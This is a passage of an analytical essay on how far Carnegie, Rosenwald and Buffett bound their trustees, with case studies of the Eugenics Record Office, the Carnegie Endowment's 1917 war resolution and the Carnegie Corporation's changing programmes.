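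Carnegie had not specified which trustees would exercise the board's discretion. Billings and Walcott ran the institution in its early years through the executive committee. The first president, Daniel Coit Gilman, had retired from Johns Hopkins University and expected a quieter job. In July 1904 he told a friend that he wanted to leave because of "infelicities of administration".

By 1907 the institution had ten departments, covering desert botany, economics and sociology, experimental evolution, geophysics, history, marine biology, the positions of stars, nutrition, the sun, and the earth's magnetism. Four of them, along with a department of embryology that opened in 1914, led to the institution's present research divisions, and the other six no longer exist. The trustees could also drop plans quickly. They allotted $40,000 to tropical exploration and took all of it back in 1906. That year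 the institution also began a project to reproduce classic works on international law, which moved in 1917 to Carnegie's peace endowment, where it fitted better.

All this happened without a court case, and the subjects that survived have mostly been productive. But the institution still needed a way to choose its subjects. In his report for 1907, Woodward answered complaints that the physical sciences received too much. He thought it wise "to pursue chiefly those researches which meet with approval, rather than opposition", from contemporary society. He meant that established sciences would prepare the way for newer ones. As a general rule for trustees with wide discretion, this could lead them to neglect research that is valuable but unpopular.

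### The Eugenics Record Office

Eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, had considerable support at the time. In 1904 the zoologist Charles Davenport persuaded the Carnegie Institution to pay for a station for experimental evolution at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island. In 1910 he founded the Eugenics Record Office on the same campus with money from Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate. According to DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, she then gave the office to the institution with a $500,000 endowment, and it became part of the institution on 1 January 1918.

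The office collected family histories from hundreds of thousands of Americans. *The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory*, a history of the office from 1910 to 1939, says that the office had trained 258 field workers by 1924 and sent many of them to asylums, orphanages and institutions for people with disabilities. They recorded physical, mental and moral traits, which the staff believed were all heritable. Harry Laughlin, the superintendent, used the records to argue in Congress for limits on immigration. He also drafted a model law for compulsory sterilisation, which more than 30 states adopted and Germany used for its own law in 1933. Virginia closely followed his draft in its 1924 act, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. Later reviewers found that Laughlin had badly misrepresented what the records showed.

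Nothing in Carnegie's deed clearly ruled this out. Heredity was a proper subject of research, and Carnegie had asked the trustees to apply knowledge to "the improvement of mankind", which is what eugenicists said they were doing. A stricter purpose clause might not have helped. The office would have qualified easily even if Carnegie had confined the institution to biology. The trustees had chosen bad science and helped to turn it into cruel laws, and a limit on subject matter gives little protection against that. Woodward's rule would not have stopped them, since most scientists respected the office until the late 1930s. Morgan was one of the few geneticists who spoke out against its research, although the institution paid for his work.

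The institution was slow to end its eugenics research. In 1935 an outside panel concluded that the work lacked scientific merit. L. C. Dunn, a Columbia geneticist on the panel, advised Merriam that July in *Letter from Dr. L. C. Dunn, Columbia University* (1935). He thought the only unique thing about the laboratory was its archive, and that if the institution had no commitment to the field, university researchers could probably do much the same work. The office stayed open for four more years, until Vannevar Bush, who became president of the institution in 1939, forced Laughlin to retire and closed the office on 31 December that year.

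The trustees could close the office because eugenics was not part of the institution's permanent purpose. If Carnegie had written it into that purpose in 1902, they might have needed a court's help to close the office. But the same freedom had let them take the office on, and they kept it for nearly 22 years. By the time they closed it, the laws the office had promoted no longer depended on it.

The institution's president apologised in August 2020 in *Statement on Eugenics Research* (Isaacs, 2020). He said there was no excuse for supporting people who used science to justify racist and ableist prejudices, and that the support had made the institution complicit in decades of brutal government action. The Hudson Institute's *Carnegie's Midnight Confession* objected that the apology understated the connection, because it said only that Davenport "received Carnegie support" when he headed a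 Carnegie department. The objection is correct, and Davenport's position gave the trustees a close view of his work even before they took over the office.

### A fund to abolish war

Carnegie's next large experiment had a simpler aim. In a letter of 14 December 1910, he gave another $10 million to trustees who were to use the income "to hasten the abolition of international war, the foulest blot upon our civilization". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reproduced most of the letter, in the reformed spelling Carnegie favoured, in its *Epitome of the Purpose, Plans and Methods of the Carnegie Endowment* (1919).

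"Lines of future action can not be wisely laid down," Carnegie wrote in the letter, and the trustees might have to try many. He therefore left them "the widest discretion as to the mesures and policy" they adopted, provided they kept the one end in view until they attained it. The 1902 deed had named several objects and allowed kindred ones, whereas the letter named one end and gave no power to modify it while war continued. The trustees therefore had more freedom over means and less over the end.

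Once civilised nations had entered into certain treaties and discarded war as disgraceful, as they had discarded duelling and slavery, the trustees would be free to choose a new purpose. They were to consider what was the next most degrading evil, or what new good would most advance mankind, and to go on doing this "from century to century without end". Carnegie thus gave each generation of trustees a procedure for choosing the next purpose.

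The trustees began by turning the goal of abolishing war into seven purposes: to study the causes of war, develop international law, educate the public, strengthen the sense of international justice, encourage friendship between nations, promote peaceful settlement of disputes and support other organisations that did these things. None of the seven used the word "abolition", although two mentioned preventing and avoiding war. The programme was reasonable given that the trustees didn't know how to abolish war, but it also made it easier for them to stay busy without asking whether abolition was any closer.

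By mid-1918 the Endowment had spent $3.2 million, more than half of it on education and international exchange. It published an inquiry into the Balkan wars, sent about 9,000 books, pamphlets and maps to a museum in Buenos Aires, and helped plan an academy of international law at The Hague. The organisers had to postpone the academy when war broke out in Europe two months before it was due to open.

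### The resolution of April 1917

The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New York Times Letter (1911)* (2015) recalls that Carnegie wrote to the newspaper in February 1911 to deny that his peace fund meant war with Germany. The United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. Thirteen days later the Endowment's trustees met in Washington and resolved unanimously that "the most effective means of promoting durable international peace is to prosecute the war" to final victory for democracy, in accordance with the President's policy.

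At the same meeting they offered the government their Division of International Law. The Secretary of State accepted within a week, and the division then worked almost entirely for his department, collecting material for the eventual peace conference. The Endowment also lent a building to the Committee on Public Information, the government's propaganda agency. In November the executive committee pledged its "loyal support" for complete victory. It argued that Germany's faith in its military power prevented peace, and that only defeat could break that faith.

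The trustees had a serious case that supporting the war was faithful to Carnegie's letter. He had set the goal of peace but let them choose the means, and they explicitly defended the war as a means. If a victorious Germany would have relied on force for another generation, defeating it might have done more for peace than publishing pamphlets. The letter did not require them to be pacifists. They could also point out that most of their ordinary work had become useless until the fighting stopped. Preparing for the peace conference was the kind of work Carnegie had paid for, since a settlement was the next real opportunity to change how nations dealt with each other.

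The case against the trustees starts from Carnegie's reason for hating war. He wrote that the crime of war was inherent because "it decides not in favor of the right, but always of the strong", and he made no exception for wars in which the right side was also the stronger. Yet the trustees now hoped that a war would decide in favour of the right. They might have answered that Carnegie had also called a nation criminal in his letter for refusing arbitration, and that Germany fitted the description. But a government can nearly always describe its enemy that way and claim that its own war will bring lasting peace. If a peace endowment accepts that argument whenever its own country fights, its purpose no longer constrains it during the wars when the constraint matters most.

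The trustees could also have taken a middle course by preparing for the peace conference and saying nothing about victory. That would have kept nearly all of the practical benefit, and people in neutral and enemy countries might have trusted the Endowment more afterwards. The resolution was probably within the trustees' legal discretion, but it was much harder to justify as a reading of what Carnegie wanted. The offer of the building to a propaganda agency was harder still to justify on those grounds.

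### Abolition recedes

After the war the Endowment returned to treaties. It campaigned for the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments, including those of Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, renounced war as a means of settling disputes. Its president, Nicholas Murray Butler, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1931. In the 1950s and 1960s the Endowment promoted the United Nations and trained diplomats from newly independent countries. In the 1970s it began trying to influence American foreign policy, and in 2007 it announced that it would become a global think tank.

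*Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, published by the donor association Philanthropy Roundtable, presents this history as the failure of a utopian aim. It says that pacifists dominated the first board, which is hard to reconcile with the unanimous vote of 1917. Its account of the later programme is more damaging. An institute that advises on foreign policy may well make some wars less likely, but it can do so indefinitely without having a plan to abolish war or even believing that anyone could.

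The Endowment's defenders can justify its giving up on treaties to ban war, because Carnegie expected his trustees to try many lines of action and this was one they had tried. But that doesn't settle whether the trustees still keep the abolition of war "unceasingly in view". If they had privately concluded that abolition was impossible, no clause would have let them adopt a more modest aim, such as fewer or smaller wars. They could go to court and argue impossibility, or they could keep the old words and describe almost any useful work on international affairs as a means to abolition. The second course is far easier, and nobody outside the board is likely to challenge it.

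### Who decides that war is over?

Early in 1914 Carnegie gave $2 million to the newly formed Church Peace Union, whose trustees came from twelve religious groups, among them Catholics, Jews, Baptists and Quakers. Its successor, the Carnegie Council, has published his letter to the trustees. They were to promote peace through arbitration. Once arbitration was established and war abolished, they were to use the income to relieve "the deserving poor and afflicted", especially people who had struggled hard and were not to blame for their poverty. Carnegie expected war to be abolished sooner than people thought, probably after Germany, Britain and the United States agreed to act together, but Britain and Germany were at war by August.

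In one respect this was a better successor purpose than the one in the 1910 letter. The Endowment's trustees would have to agree on the next most degrading evil before they could spend anything on it, and with 28 trustees that might take years. The Church Peace Union's trustees would have a default, which was to feed the poor. After the abolition of war, two-thirds of them could also choose any better use "for the good of their fellow men". But while nations still fought, even a two-thirds vote couldn't move the money from peace to the poor or to anything else.

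Carnegie doesn't say in either letter who decides that war has been abolished. Presumably the trustees would, because both letters tell them what to do next and nobody else holds the money. A bare majority of the Endowment's trustees could decide it, since Carnegie let a majority act for the whole board. The Church Peace Union's letter requires a two-thirds vote only for choosing a different use for the money. If its ordinary decisions need a simple majority, eight of the fifteen trustees could declare war abolished and start relieving poverty, but they would need two more votes to choose a different use, such as schools.

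The trustees would also have to decide what counted as abolishing war. The 1914 letter refers in one place to war being abolished and in another to its abolition "by the leading nations", which might leave smaller countries still fighting. The 1910 letter concerns only "international war between so-cald civilized nations", so a civil war would not count against success. Its test combines publicly checkable treaties with a change in moral attitudes, which nobody can measure precisely. Newspapers simplified the test at once. The Spectator (1910) reported that the money would be used against the next evil after "the establishment of universal peace", a much harder condition to meet.

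The Kellogg-Briand Pact shows how trustees could declare success too early. In 1929 a board tired of the subject could have pointed to the pact, in which the leading powers had renounced war, and declared that the civilised world now regarded war as disgraceful. Within a few years the board would have been proved wrong, with its money already committed to something else. Trustees and staff who have spent their careers on peace are more likely to declare success too late, since success would make their expertise obsolete. A founder could reduce both risks by naming an outside judge, or by requiring a set number of years without war.

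Both letters also cover only the case where the effort succeeds. Carnegie was so sure war would end that he didn't say what his trustees should do if they came to think it never would. In 1911, however, he gave the trustees of the Carnegie Corporation full authority to change its policies and causes.

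## Carnegie Corporation: full authority to the trustees

By 1911 Carnegie was in his mid-seventies, still had more than $150 million, and was tired of deciding who should get it. Elihu Root, a friend who had advised several presidents, suggested a trust that could take most of the fortune and keep distributing it after his death. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Carnegie Trusts and Institutions* (2007), Carnegie called it a corporation because he had already used most of the usual names on earlier gifts. He gave it $125 million in 1911 and 1912, which made it the largest philanthropic trust yet created.

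The New York legislature chartered the Corporation on 9 June 1911. On 11 November, Carnegie assigned the trustees $25 million in a letter, the *Deed of Gift* (1911). He gave them more freedom in the letter than he had given the trustees of his research institution or his peace endowment, but the charter turned out to be narrower than the letter.

### The letter of November 1911

Carnegie first explained why he wouldn't bind his trustees. "Conditions upon the erth inevitably change," he wrote in his simplified spelling, so "no wise man will bind Trustees forever to certain paths, causes or institutions". He disclaimed any intention of doing so. His reason concerns changing circumstances. He didn't say that he expected his trustees to hold different values from his own, though nothing in the passage forbids it. He left open most of what a foundation decides: the means it uses (paths), the bodies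 that receive its grants (institutions), and something close to its ends (causes).

Carnegie then gave the trustees "full authority to change policy or causes hitherto aided". This power covers what the Corporation had been funding, but he did not mention its legal purpose. The natural reading is that the causes were libraries and technical schools, which the Corporation aided to serve the purpose in its charter. The trustees could use the power "from time to time", so one generation's choice would not bind the next.

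They could use it "when this, in their opinion, has become necessary or desirable". A court applying cy pres would need proof that the old purpose was no longer workable, whereas Carnegie's trustees needed only to think that something else would be better. A critic challenging them under the letter would have to argue that they hadn't honestly formed that opinion, which is much harder than arguing that they were wrong. Unlike the deed of 1902, this passage didn't require a special majority.

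People quote the last sentence: "They shall best conform to my wishes by using their own judgment." It has two plausible readings. Carnegie may have wished only that the trustees think for themselves, in which case his other beliefs are irrelevant. Or he may still have had wishes about what the money should achieve, and thought that trustees who knew the circumstances would fulfil those wishes better than trustees who followed old instructions. The word "best" slightly favours the second reading, since it compares ways of conforming to wishes he evidently still had.

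### A narrower charter

The charter, in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Charter, Constitution, and Bylaws*, states one purpose, "the advancement and diffusion of knowledge and understanding", and limits it to "the people of the United States". The trustees were to pursue this purpose by aiding technical schools, universities, libraries, scientific research, hero funds and useful publications, and by "such other agencies and means" as they found appropriate. Hero funds, which honour people for acts of heroism, don't obviously diffuse knowledge, but Carnegie presumably listed them because he had already founded several.

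So the charter left the means open but fixed the purpose and the beneficiaries. The trustees were to use their judgment only about how to "best promote its objects". In his letter, Carnegie could promise not to hold them to his favourite causes, but he couldn't release a New York corporation from the statute that created it.

The first difficulty was geographical, because Carnegie had paid for libraries across the English-speaking world and wanted part of the Corporation's money to go to the British Empire. In April 1917, while he was still its president, the legislature passed an act letting the Corporation administer funds given to it for use in Canada or the British colonies. According to *Men of Wealth*, a 1935 New Zealand newspaper article, the Corporation set aside $10 million for this.

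The legislature had to return to the subject twice. In 1948 it let the trustees use the income from $12 million of their general funds abroad and added the British dominions to the permitted places. A fixed sum becomes a smaller share of an endowment as the endowment grows, and in 1961 the legislature replaced the $12 million with 7.4 per cent of the general funds, almost exactly the share that $10 million had been of the original $135 million. The 1961 act also defined the eligible countries as those that had been British dominions or colonies on 3 April 1948, so a colony stayed eligible after it became independent.

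The trustees had a similar problem with money, because the charter allowed them to spend only income. An act of 1970 let them count realised investment gains as income.

The trustees could not have made these changes themselves. Two-thirds of the board can amend the Corporation's constitution, but that constitution repeats the charter's purpose and must be consistent with state law. This limit seems to have done little harm, since the legislature kept granting what the Corporation needed. But sending money to Canada was hardly controversial. A legislature might well refuse a change that divided its voters, and a founder's letter about full authority would not let the trustees make the change without it.

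The letter still mattered within the charter's limits. Long practice had helped tie the Los Angeles hospital corporation to running a hospital, but Carnegie's letter would make it hard to argue that years of building libraries had dedicated the Corporation's money to library buildings.

The geographical limit is still visible in the grants. Since 2004 the Corporation has paid to improve libraries in South Africa, Uganda, Tanzania, Ghana and Nigeria, all of which fall within the 1961 definition. Its programmes in the former Soviet Union need a different justification, presumably that they add to what Americans know about the region. As late as 1982, Pifer's *Annual Report Essays 1966-1982* opened with a statement of purpose that named Americans and the people of "certain countries" that were or had been in the British Commonwealth. The current fact sheet, the Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *Information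 for Media*, describes the founding purpose as advancing and diffusing knowledge and understanding, without specifying among whom.

### The end of the library buildings

At first the Corporation continued what Carnegie had already been doing. He ran it through an executive committee of himself, his private secretary James Bertram and his financial agent Robert Franks. The other trustees were the presidents of his five earlier American organisations, several of which received large grants. One of these presidents, Henry Pritchett, later said Carnegie had "simply incorporated himself". Lenkowsky (2011), a scholar of philanthropy at Indiana University, quotes the remark in Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Carnegie Corporation Turns 100*.

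Pritchett soon raised doubts about the public libraries, the best-known part of Carnegie's giving. Carnegie and the Corporation spent about $56 million on 2,509 buildings. Under the usual terms, Carnegie paid for the building and the town promised to spend a tenth of that sum each year on books and upkeep. At Pritchett's suggestion, the Corporation commissioned Alvin Johnson, an economist at Cornell, to find out how the libraries were doing. Johnson concluded in 1915 that many gave poor service because they had no trained librarians. He recommended paying for training and for central services to select and catalogue books.

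Bertram was furious because he thought the report went against Carnegie's wishes. He had handled the towns' applications for years, so he was also defending his own work. Pritchett had interests of his own too. He ran the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, and Lenkowsky notes how well Johnson's conclusions suited him.

The Corporation made its last grants for library buildings in 1917. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Andrew Carnegie’s Library Legacy* (2025) attributes this to a wartime shortage of materials and workers. Latham (2010), in *Clergy of the Mind*, describes Johnson's study, and a later one by William Learned, as means to a planned withdrawal from library construction. The shortage probably explains why the trustees stopped in 1917, but Johnson's findings are probably why they didn't start again after the war. In 1926 they began a ten-year, $5 million programme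 to strengthen the library profession, which included a $2 million endowment for the American Library Association and money for the first graduate library school.

Carnegie lived until 1919, but there is little sign of what he thought. He was increasingly infirm, and the war had left him deeply depressed, so his silence is weak evidence that he approved. It is much weaker evidence than his 1907 letter to the trustees of his research institution, in which he explicitly endorsed their work.

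Still, the decision is a clear example of what the 1911 letter allowed. Library buildings were the most obvious of the causes "hitherto aided". The trustees had commissioned evidence, and they moved the money to something with the same goal. Carnegie had ranked a free library as the best gift to a community only if the community would maintain it, and Johnson had found that many libraries were not serving their towns well. Carnegie did love building libraries, as Bertram said, but he had foreseen that his trustees might want to stop funding something he loved and had told them they could.

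### From research to public policy

After the First World War the trustees moved further into research. They initially funded the National Research Council, which was meant to help the federal government use scientific knowledge. At the end of 1920 they gave early support to the National Bureau of Economic Research, where the economist Wesley Mitchell directed studies of unemployment and the business cycle. Pritchett hoped that reliable figures would counter the "propaganda of misinformation" he thought was pushing the country towards socialism. Carnegie would probably have shared this political motive.

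The Corporation's most influential grant of the period did not go as planned. In 1935 the trustees decided to review their support for the education of Black Americans, a cause inherited from Carnegie. They recruited Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish social scientist, for a fresh view, and expected an analysis that would guide future grants. Myrdal instead wrote a two-volume account of the gap between American ideals of equality and the country's racial discrimination. By the time he published *An American Dilemma* in 1944, the trustees' interests had shifted, and the Corporation largely ignored it. The book still helped to inspire the civil rights movement. It fell within the charter, since few studies have done more to help Americans understand their own country. The trustees deserve credit for hiring an outsider and letting him reach his own conclusions, but they did not foresee the result.

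From the 1960s the Corporation turned to influencing federal policy. John Gardner, its president from 1955, helped to develop the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965, which first gave public schools substantial federal money, and then joined President Johnson's cabinet. Gardner's successor, Alan Pifer, went further. The historian Ellen Condliffe Lagemann concluded that "developing blueprints for federal action" became one of Pifer's central strategies, and her book *The Politics of Knowledge* calls its chapter on these years "Steadfast Liberalism". Corporation grants for research on young children laid the groundwork for Head Start, the federal preschool programme, and a commission it sponsored provided the basis for the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967. The Corporation also helped to create *Sesame Street*.

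Two later publications were more radical. *Inequality* (1972), by the sociologist Christopher Jencks and others, grew out of grants to re-examine an earlier finding that families and classmates affected children's achievement far more than school facilities did. It concluded that better schools would do little to reduce inequality, and argued for redistributing economic rewards more directly, through "what other countries usually call socialism". *All Our Children* (1977), by a council that the Corporation had sponsored for seven years, called for more generous income support and a policy of full employment.

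In November 1971, the trustees resolved to spend less time on individual grants and more on whether the Corporation's fields were still of "critical and continuing importance", and to consider from time to time whether to enter new areas or leave old ones. They also resolved that they needed to know about changes of direction "well before they occur". This suggests that the staff had sometimes told them about changes too late for them to have much influence. If so, part of the judgment that Carnegie gave to the trustees had passed to the staff. The board reaffirmed the resolution in 1998.

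After Pifer, the programme changed again. David Hamburg, a physician who became president in 1982, added work on relations with the Soviet Union and on preventing war. His successor, Vartan Gregorian, returned to teacher education and school reform, and added a programme on public understanding of Islam.

### A new name and a newer aim

On 9 June 2026, its 115th anniversary, the Corporation began to call itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation. Ford (2026), in *What Would Andrew Carnegie Think?*, explained on its behalf that it was neither a business nor confined to New York, and that people confused it with the other Carnegie institutions. She quoted the last sentence of the 1911 letter and wrote that the change honoured Carnegie's wishes. The change hardly needed the letter's support, because the new name is only an assumed name registered with the state and the legal entity is still Carnegie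 Corporation of New York.

The change in the foundation's aim matters more than its new name. The foundation, which had an endowment of $4.8 billion in September 2025 and a grant budget of $221 million for fiscal year 2026, now says it works to reduce political polarization by supporting education, democracy and peace. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor Intent Watch* (2026) treats this as a new mission statement that arrived with the new name, while the Andrew Carnegie Foundation maintains that its mission and priorities have not changed. The aim is older than the name, since the Carnegie Corporation of New York was already describing its latest library grants as part of a commitment to reducing polarization by January 2025.

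The aim fits the charter fairly well if "understanding" includes people understanding one another. It also has some basis in Carnegie's writing, since he hoped philanthropy would bring about "the reconciliation of the rich and the poor". But knowledge and harmony can conflict. If a scholar proposed a study as important as Myrdal's that the trustees expected to anger half the country, the application would be strong under the charter but might be weak under the new aim. The trustees can favor grants that reduce division over others that would advance knowledge equally well. If they rejected valuable research because it was divisive, they would be replacing the charter's purpose with their own, which the letter gave them no authority to do.

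### Did the trustees contradict Carnegie?

Lenkowsky accepts that the trustees have mostly worked in fields that Carnegie thought important, but he criticizes the beliefs behind their work. Carnegie thought the economic system that had made him rich was fundamentally good, despite the inequality it caused. He saw philanthropy as a way to share its benefits without a harmful growth in government, and he wanted to help people who were trying to help themselves. Lenkowsky thinks the Corporation came to see inequality as a sign that the system was flawed, asked government to do what philanthropy could not, and almost stopped distinguishing between people who deserved help and people who did not.

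Some of this is persuasive. *All Our Children* blamed the economic system for its effects on families, and Lenkowsky reports, citing Lagemann, that people at the Corporation thought it worthwhile. It is hard to imagine Carnegie agreeing. *Inequality* is weaker evidence, because the trustees had paid researchers to re-examine some data, and a foundation that exists to advance knowledge can't require its researchers to reach the founder's conclusions.

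Carnegie was also less opposed to government than the criticism suggests. American Heritage's *The Rich Man's Burden And How Andrew Carnegie Unloaded It* (2025) describes his two-part 1889 essay on wealth, later known as *The Gospel of Wealth*, in which he approved of heavy inheritance taxes and left the poorest people to the care of "the city or the State". His library grants required towns to tax themselves. Lenkowsky acknowledges that Carnegie supported public spending when he thought it would help the economic system. A federal programme to prepare poor children for school might have appealed to him.

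The trustees' defenders can reply that Carnegie disclaimed any wish to bind them. This is a nearly conclusive defence of their authority. The trustees didn't need his agreement to fund Jencks or to stop building libraries, and Lenkowsky concedes that Carnegie gave them considerable power to set the Corporation's course. But a founder can give trustees the right to decide and still be disappointed by their decisions, so the reply doesn't show that Carnegie would have approved of what they did. The foundation claims more than the reply supports when it presents its choices as honouring his wishes.

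Philanthropy Roundtable calls the 1911 letter an "odd statement" from a man with such clear beliefs about free enterprise and self-reliance. It is less odd given that he had told the trustees of a fund for his Scottish home town to "try many things freely, but discard just as freely", according to the Carnegie Medal of Philanthropy's *Carnegie Dunfermline Trust*. By creating the Corporation, he had also already departed from his own essay, in which he wrote that there was nothing worthy in leaving others to give away one's fortune after death.

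### What drift can still mean

Drift means moving away from what the founder wanted. Carnegie wanted his trustees to use their own judgment, so a new programme is not drift merely because it differs from an old one or because he would have disliked it. Otherwise, they would have authority to make only the decisions he would have made himself.

The Corporation would still drift if it gradually stopped promoting knowledge and understanding, or if it spent more than the permitted share on people outside the United States. Carnegie's money went to a corporation with that purpose, and his letter did not free it from either limit.

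The trustees could also drift without breaking the charter, by ceasing to exercise judgment. They might let the staff choose the programme, follow academic fashion, or favour organisations that they also run. Building libraries for decades after Johnson's report, simply because Carnegie liked libraries, would also have been drift, because he had instructed the trustees to use their own judgment.

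In its strongest form, Lenkowsky's criticism is that the Corporation relied so much on experts that it absorbed their political assumptions as these changed over the century. The trustees did what Carnegie asked if they considered the new assumptions and found them convincing, but not if they absorbed them without noticing, whatever the merits of the programmes. The 1971 resolution is some evidence that they didn't notice. The library decision is a better example of judgment, because the trustees had a specific finding to consider and a colleague who objected loudly.

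Carnegie's wider views can count as evidence about how to use the discretion he gave, but they can't override it. The best evidence concerns this money specifically, such as the charter's list of things to aid and the grants he made as the Corporation's president. His advice to other trustees is the next best, because it helps explain what he meant by judgment. *The Gospel of Wealth* deserves less weight. He wrote it 22 years before the letter, as advice to millionaires about their own giving, and added that he did not expect "general concurrence" on the best uses of wealth. Trustees can take from it the question of whether a grant helps people advance by their own efforts, but they can't use it to settle whether to fund a study of income support. His remark in 1915 that his business was "to do as much good in the world as I can", quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Letters to Andrew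 Carnegie* (2019), is too general to rule anything out.

The trustees can make Carnegie's views matter more by appealing to them. In 2001 the Carnegie institutions jointly rededicated themselves to the missions "for which he endowed us", and the foundation now uses his signature as its logo. It tells the public that education, democracy and peace were the issues he considered most important. When the foundation uses Carnegie's beliefs to justify a programme, critics can fairly cite the beliefs it leaves out, including his faith in self-help and his distrust of indiscriminate charity. The trustees may reject those beliefs, but they should then defend the programme on its merits.

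## Rosenwald and Buffett: wide discretion with a limit on time or votes

Carnegie let the trustees of his Corporation change its causes, but he wanted the fund to be permanent, and its charter allowed them to spend only income. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the mail-order company Sears, Roebuck, thought permanence would harm even a fund with an open purpose. He let his trustees choose what to support but set a deadline for spending all the money. The investor Warren Buffett, who died on 1 December 2026, also left the use of his fortune open, but he planned to require his three children to agree unanimously before they gave any of it away. Both men held an old suspicion of founders who try to control their money after death.

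### The case against control by the dead

The French economist Turgot, later a finance minister to Louis XVI, set out this suspicion in 1757 in an article on foundations for Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. He defined a founder as a man who wants the effects of his will to last for ever. *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* explains that he judged foundations only by their usefulness to the public. He thought most failed this test because they locked up capital that could have been productive and encouraged idleness by feeding people for nothing.

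Turgot also argued that even a useful foundation would not stay useful. Society's needs change. Europe was still covered with leper houses, though leprosy had long since become rare there, and foundations created for the Crusades had outlived them. A founder also can't pass on his enthusiasm to the people who will run the foundation a century later. Turgot thought short-sighted individuals had no right to bind generations not yet born. He wrote that if everyone who ever lived had kept a tomb, the living would have to overturn the tombs to find land to farm. He concluded that the government could reform or abolish old foundations.

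These last two arguments need different remedies. A founder can deal with changing needs by giving trustees wide discretion, as Carnegie did. But discretion doesn't keep trustees enthusiastic, and it may do more harm when they no longer care.

In an 1833 essay on church and corporation property, John Stuart Mill argued that the law should protect a founder's directions during his life and for as long afterwards as a prudent man could be expected to foresee. He didn't fix the number of years but thought it should be moderate. After that period, the state could redirect the money. Mill pointed out that a will records what a man wanted on one day, and that he might have changed his mind the next.

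In "Endowments" (1869), Mill defended endowments against reformers who wanted to do without them altogether. He wanted founders to stay free to pay for experiments that neither the government nor the market would support, provided that later generations could revise the result.

Some of the hostility to endowments had little to do with foresight. *Perpetual Foundations* (2020), a blog post on Mill's earlier essay, notes that attacks on endowments had long been an anti-Catholic theme by Mill's day. Unlike Rosenwald's remedy, Turgot's and Mill's relied on the state to revise an endowment's purpose, and a state has purposes of its own, as the Smithsonian's curators have recently found.

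### Rosenwald's objection to perpetual funds

Rosenwald had spoken against endowments, which he called "perpetuities", for about 20 years before he wrote about them. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, a large gift to his own foundation drew so much publicity that magazines asked him to explain his ideas. He published one article in the *Saturday Evening Post* in January 1929 and a more scholarly one, "Principles of Public Giving", in the *Atlantic Monthly* that spring.

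Part of Rosenwald's *Atlantic* essay repeats the familiar case against narrow purposes, and Carnegie would have agreed with it. One of Rosenwald's examples was orphan asylums. People who looked after orphans had come to prefer placing them with families, but money given for asylums could pay only for asylums.

Rosenwald then argued that a broad purpose was not enough. He thought that trustees who have to keep the capital intact come to see that as their main job. As they and their officers grow old, they worry more about conserving the fund than about doing the most good with it, and a bureaucracy grows up around them. If trustees had to spend the whole fund within a generation, there would be less time and less reason for this to happen.

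He also thought present needs were urgent and that later generations would produce their own wealth and donors. JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* printed his objection to injecting the fortunes of his day into the nation's affairs "five hundred or a thousand years hence". He compared charitable money to the manna in the Bible, which melted at the end of each day. But he didn't want trustees to rush. For institutions that needed lasting support, he suggested letting trustees spend a limited part of the capital each year, perhaps 5 to 10 per cent.

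Rosenwald's claim about ageing trustees is plausible, but he offered it as an observation, without systematic evidence. The Carnegie boards provide evidence both for and against it. One took nearly 22 years to close the Eugenics Record Office, while another abandoned library buildings, the founder's favourite cause, within six years of the board's creation. Rosenwald's argument about later donors is stronger for some problems than for others. A child who needed a school in 1929 couldn't wait for donors in 1960. But if nobody yet knows how to solve a problem, money may do more good later, and future donors may not replace what has already been spent.

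### The Rosenwald Fund

Rosenwald created his foundation in 1917 for "the well-being of mankind", a purpose about as broad as the law allows. In 1928 he reorganised it under a professional president, Edwin Embree, and gave it another 20,000 shares of Sears stock. In a letter that April he asked the trustees to accept the shares on the understanding that they would spend the entire fund, capital as well as income, within 25 years of his death. The condition covered both the new gift and the money the fund already had. By Rosenwald's account, the trustees agreed willingly. He died in January 1932, so the deadline was January 1957.

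The schools are the best-known result. Between 1912 and 1930 his money helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the South, according to American Heritage's *Imaginative Philanthropy* (1994). Rosenwald and the fund usually paid only part of the cost, and local people and public authorities had to provide the rest. He wanted the grants to lead to local taxation, not permanent dependence on charity. This method suits a fund with a deadline, because a school district can keep a school open after the fund closes.

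The fund also supported libraries, health services and Black colleges, and gave fellowships to several hundred writers, artists and scholars, most of them Black, including Marian Anderson, Ralph Ellison and Zora Neale Hurston. The trustees didn't need a new purpose clause for any of this, and they shifted spending from buildings to people largely as they saw fit.

The fund closed in 1948, about nine years early, so the deadline never forced the trustees to stop. The deadline may have encouraged them to finish, since they already thought of the fund as temporary, but its effect is hard to separate from that of their own decision. The fund missed the years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, when its experience and contacts in the South might have been especially useful.

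It also spent only about $22 million, far less than Rosenwald had hoped. He had spoken of spending at least $75 million in capital and interest, although that figure may have included some of his other giving. The fund had kept most of its money in Sears stock, which lost most of its value after the crash of 1929, and it had to cut its programmes sharply. A permanent foundation with the same holdings would also have suffered, but it could have waited longer for the shares to recover. A founder who sets a deadline should probably also tell the trustees to diversify.

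### Buffett's letters, 2010 to 2026

In 2010 Buffett wanted something close to Rosenwald's deadline. In his letter for the Giving Pledge, a campaign to persuade very rich people to give away at least half their wealth, he planned for charities to spend the proceeds of his shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, within ten years of the settlement of his estate. He wanted none of it to go into endowments. "I want the money spent on current needs," he wrote, as quoted by Hanson (2026), in *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?*

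Buffett later chose his children, Susie, Howard and Peter, to distribute the money. In 2023 he confirmed that they would have to act unanimously. He announced in June 2024 that 99.5 per cent of his remaining wealth would go to a new charitable trust under their control, and that they would have about ten years after his death to give it away, according to *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

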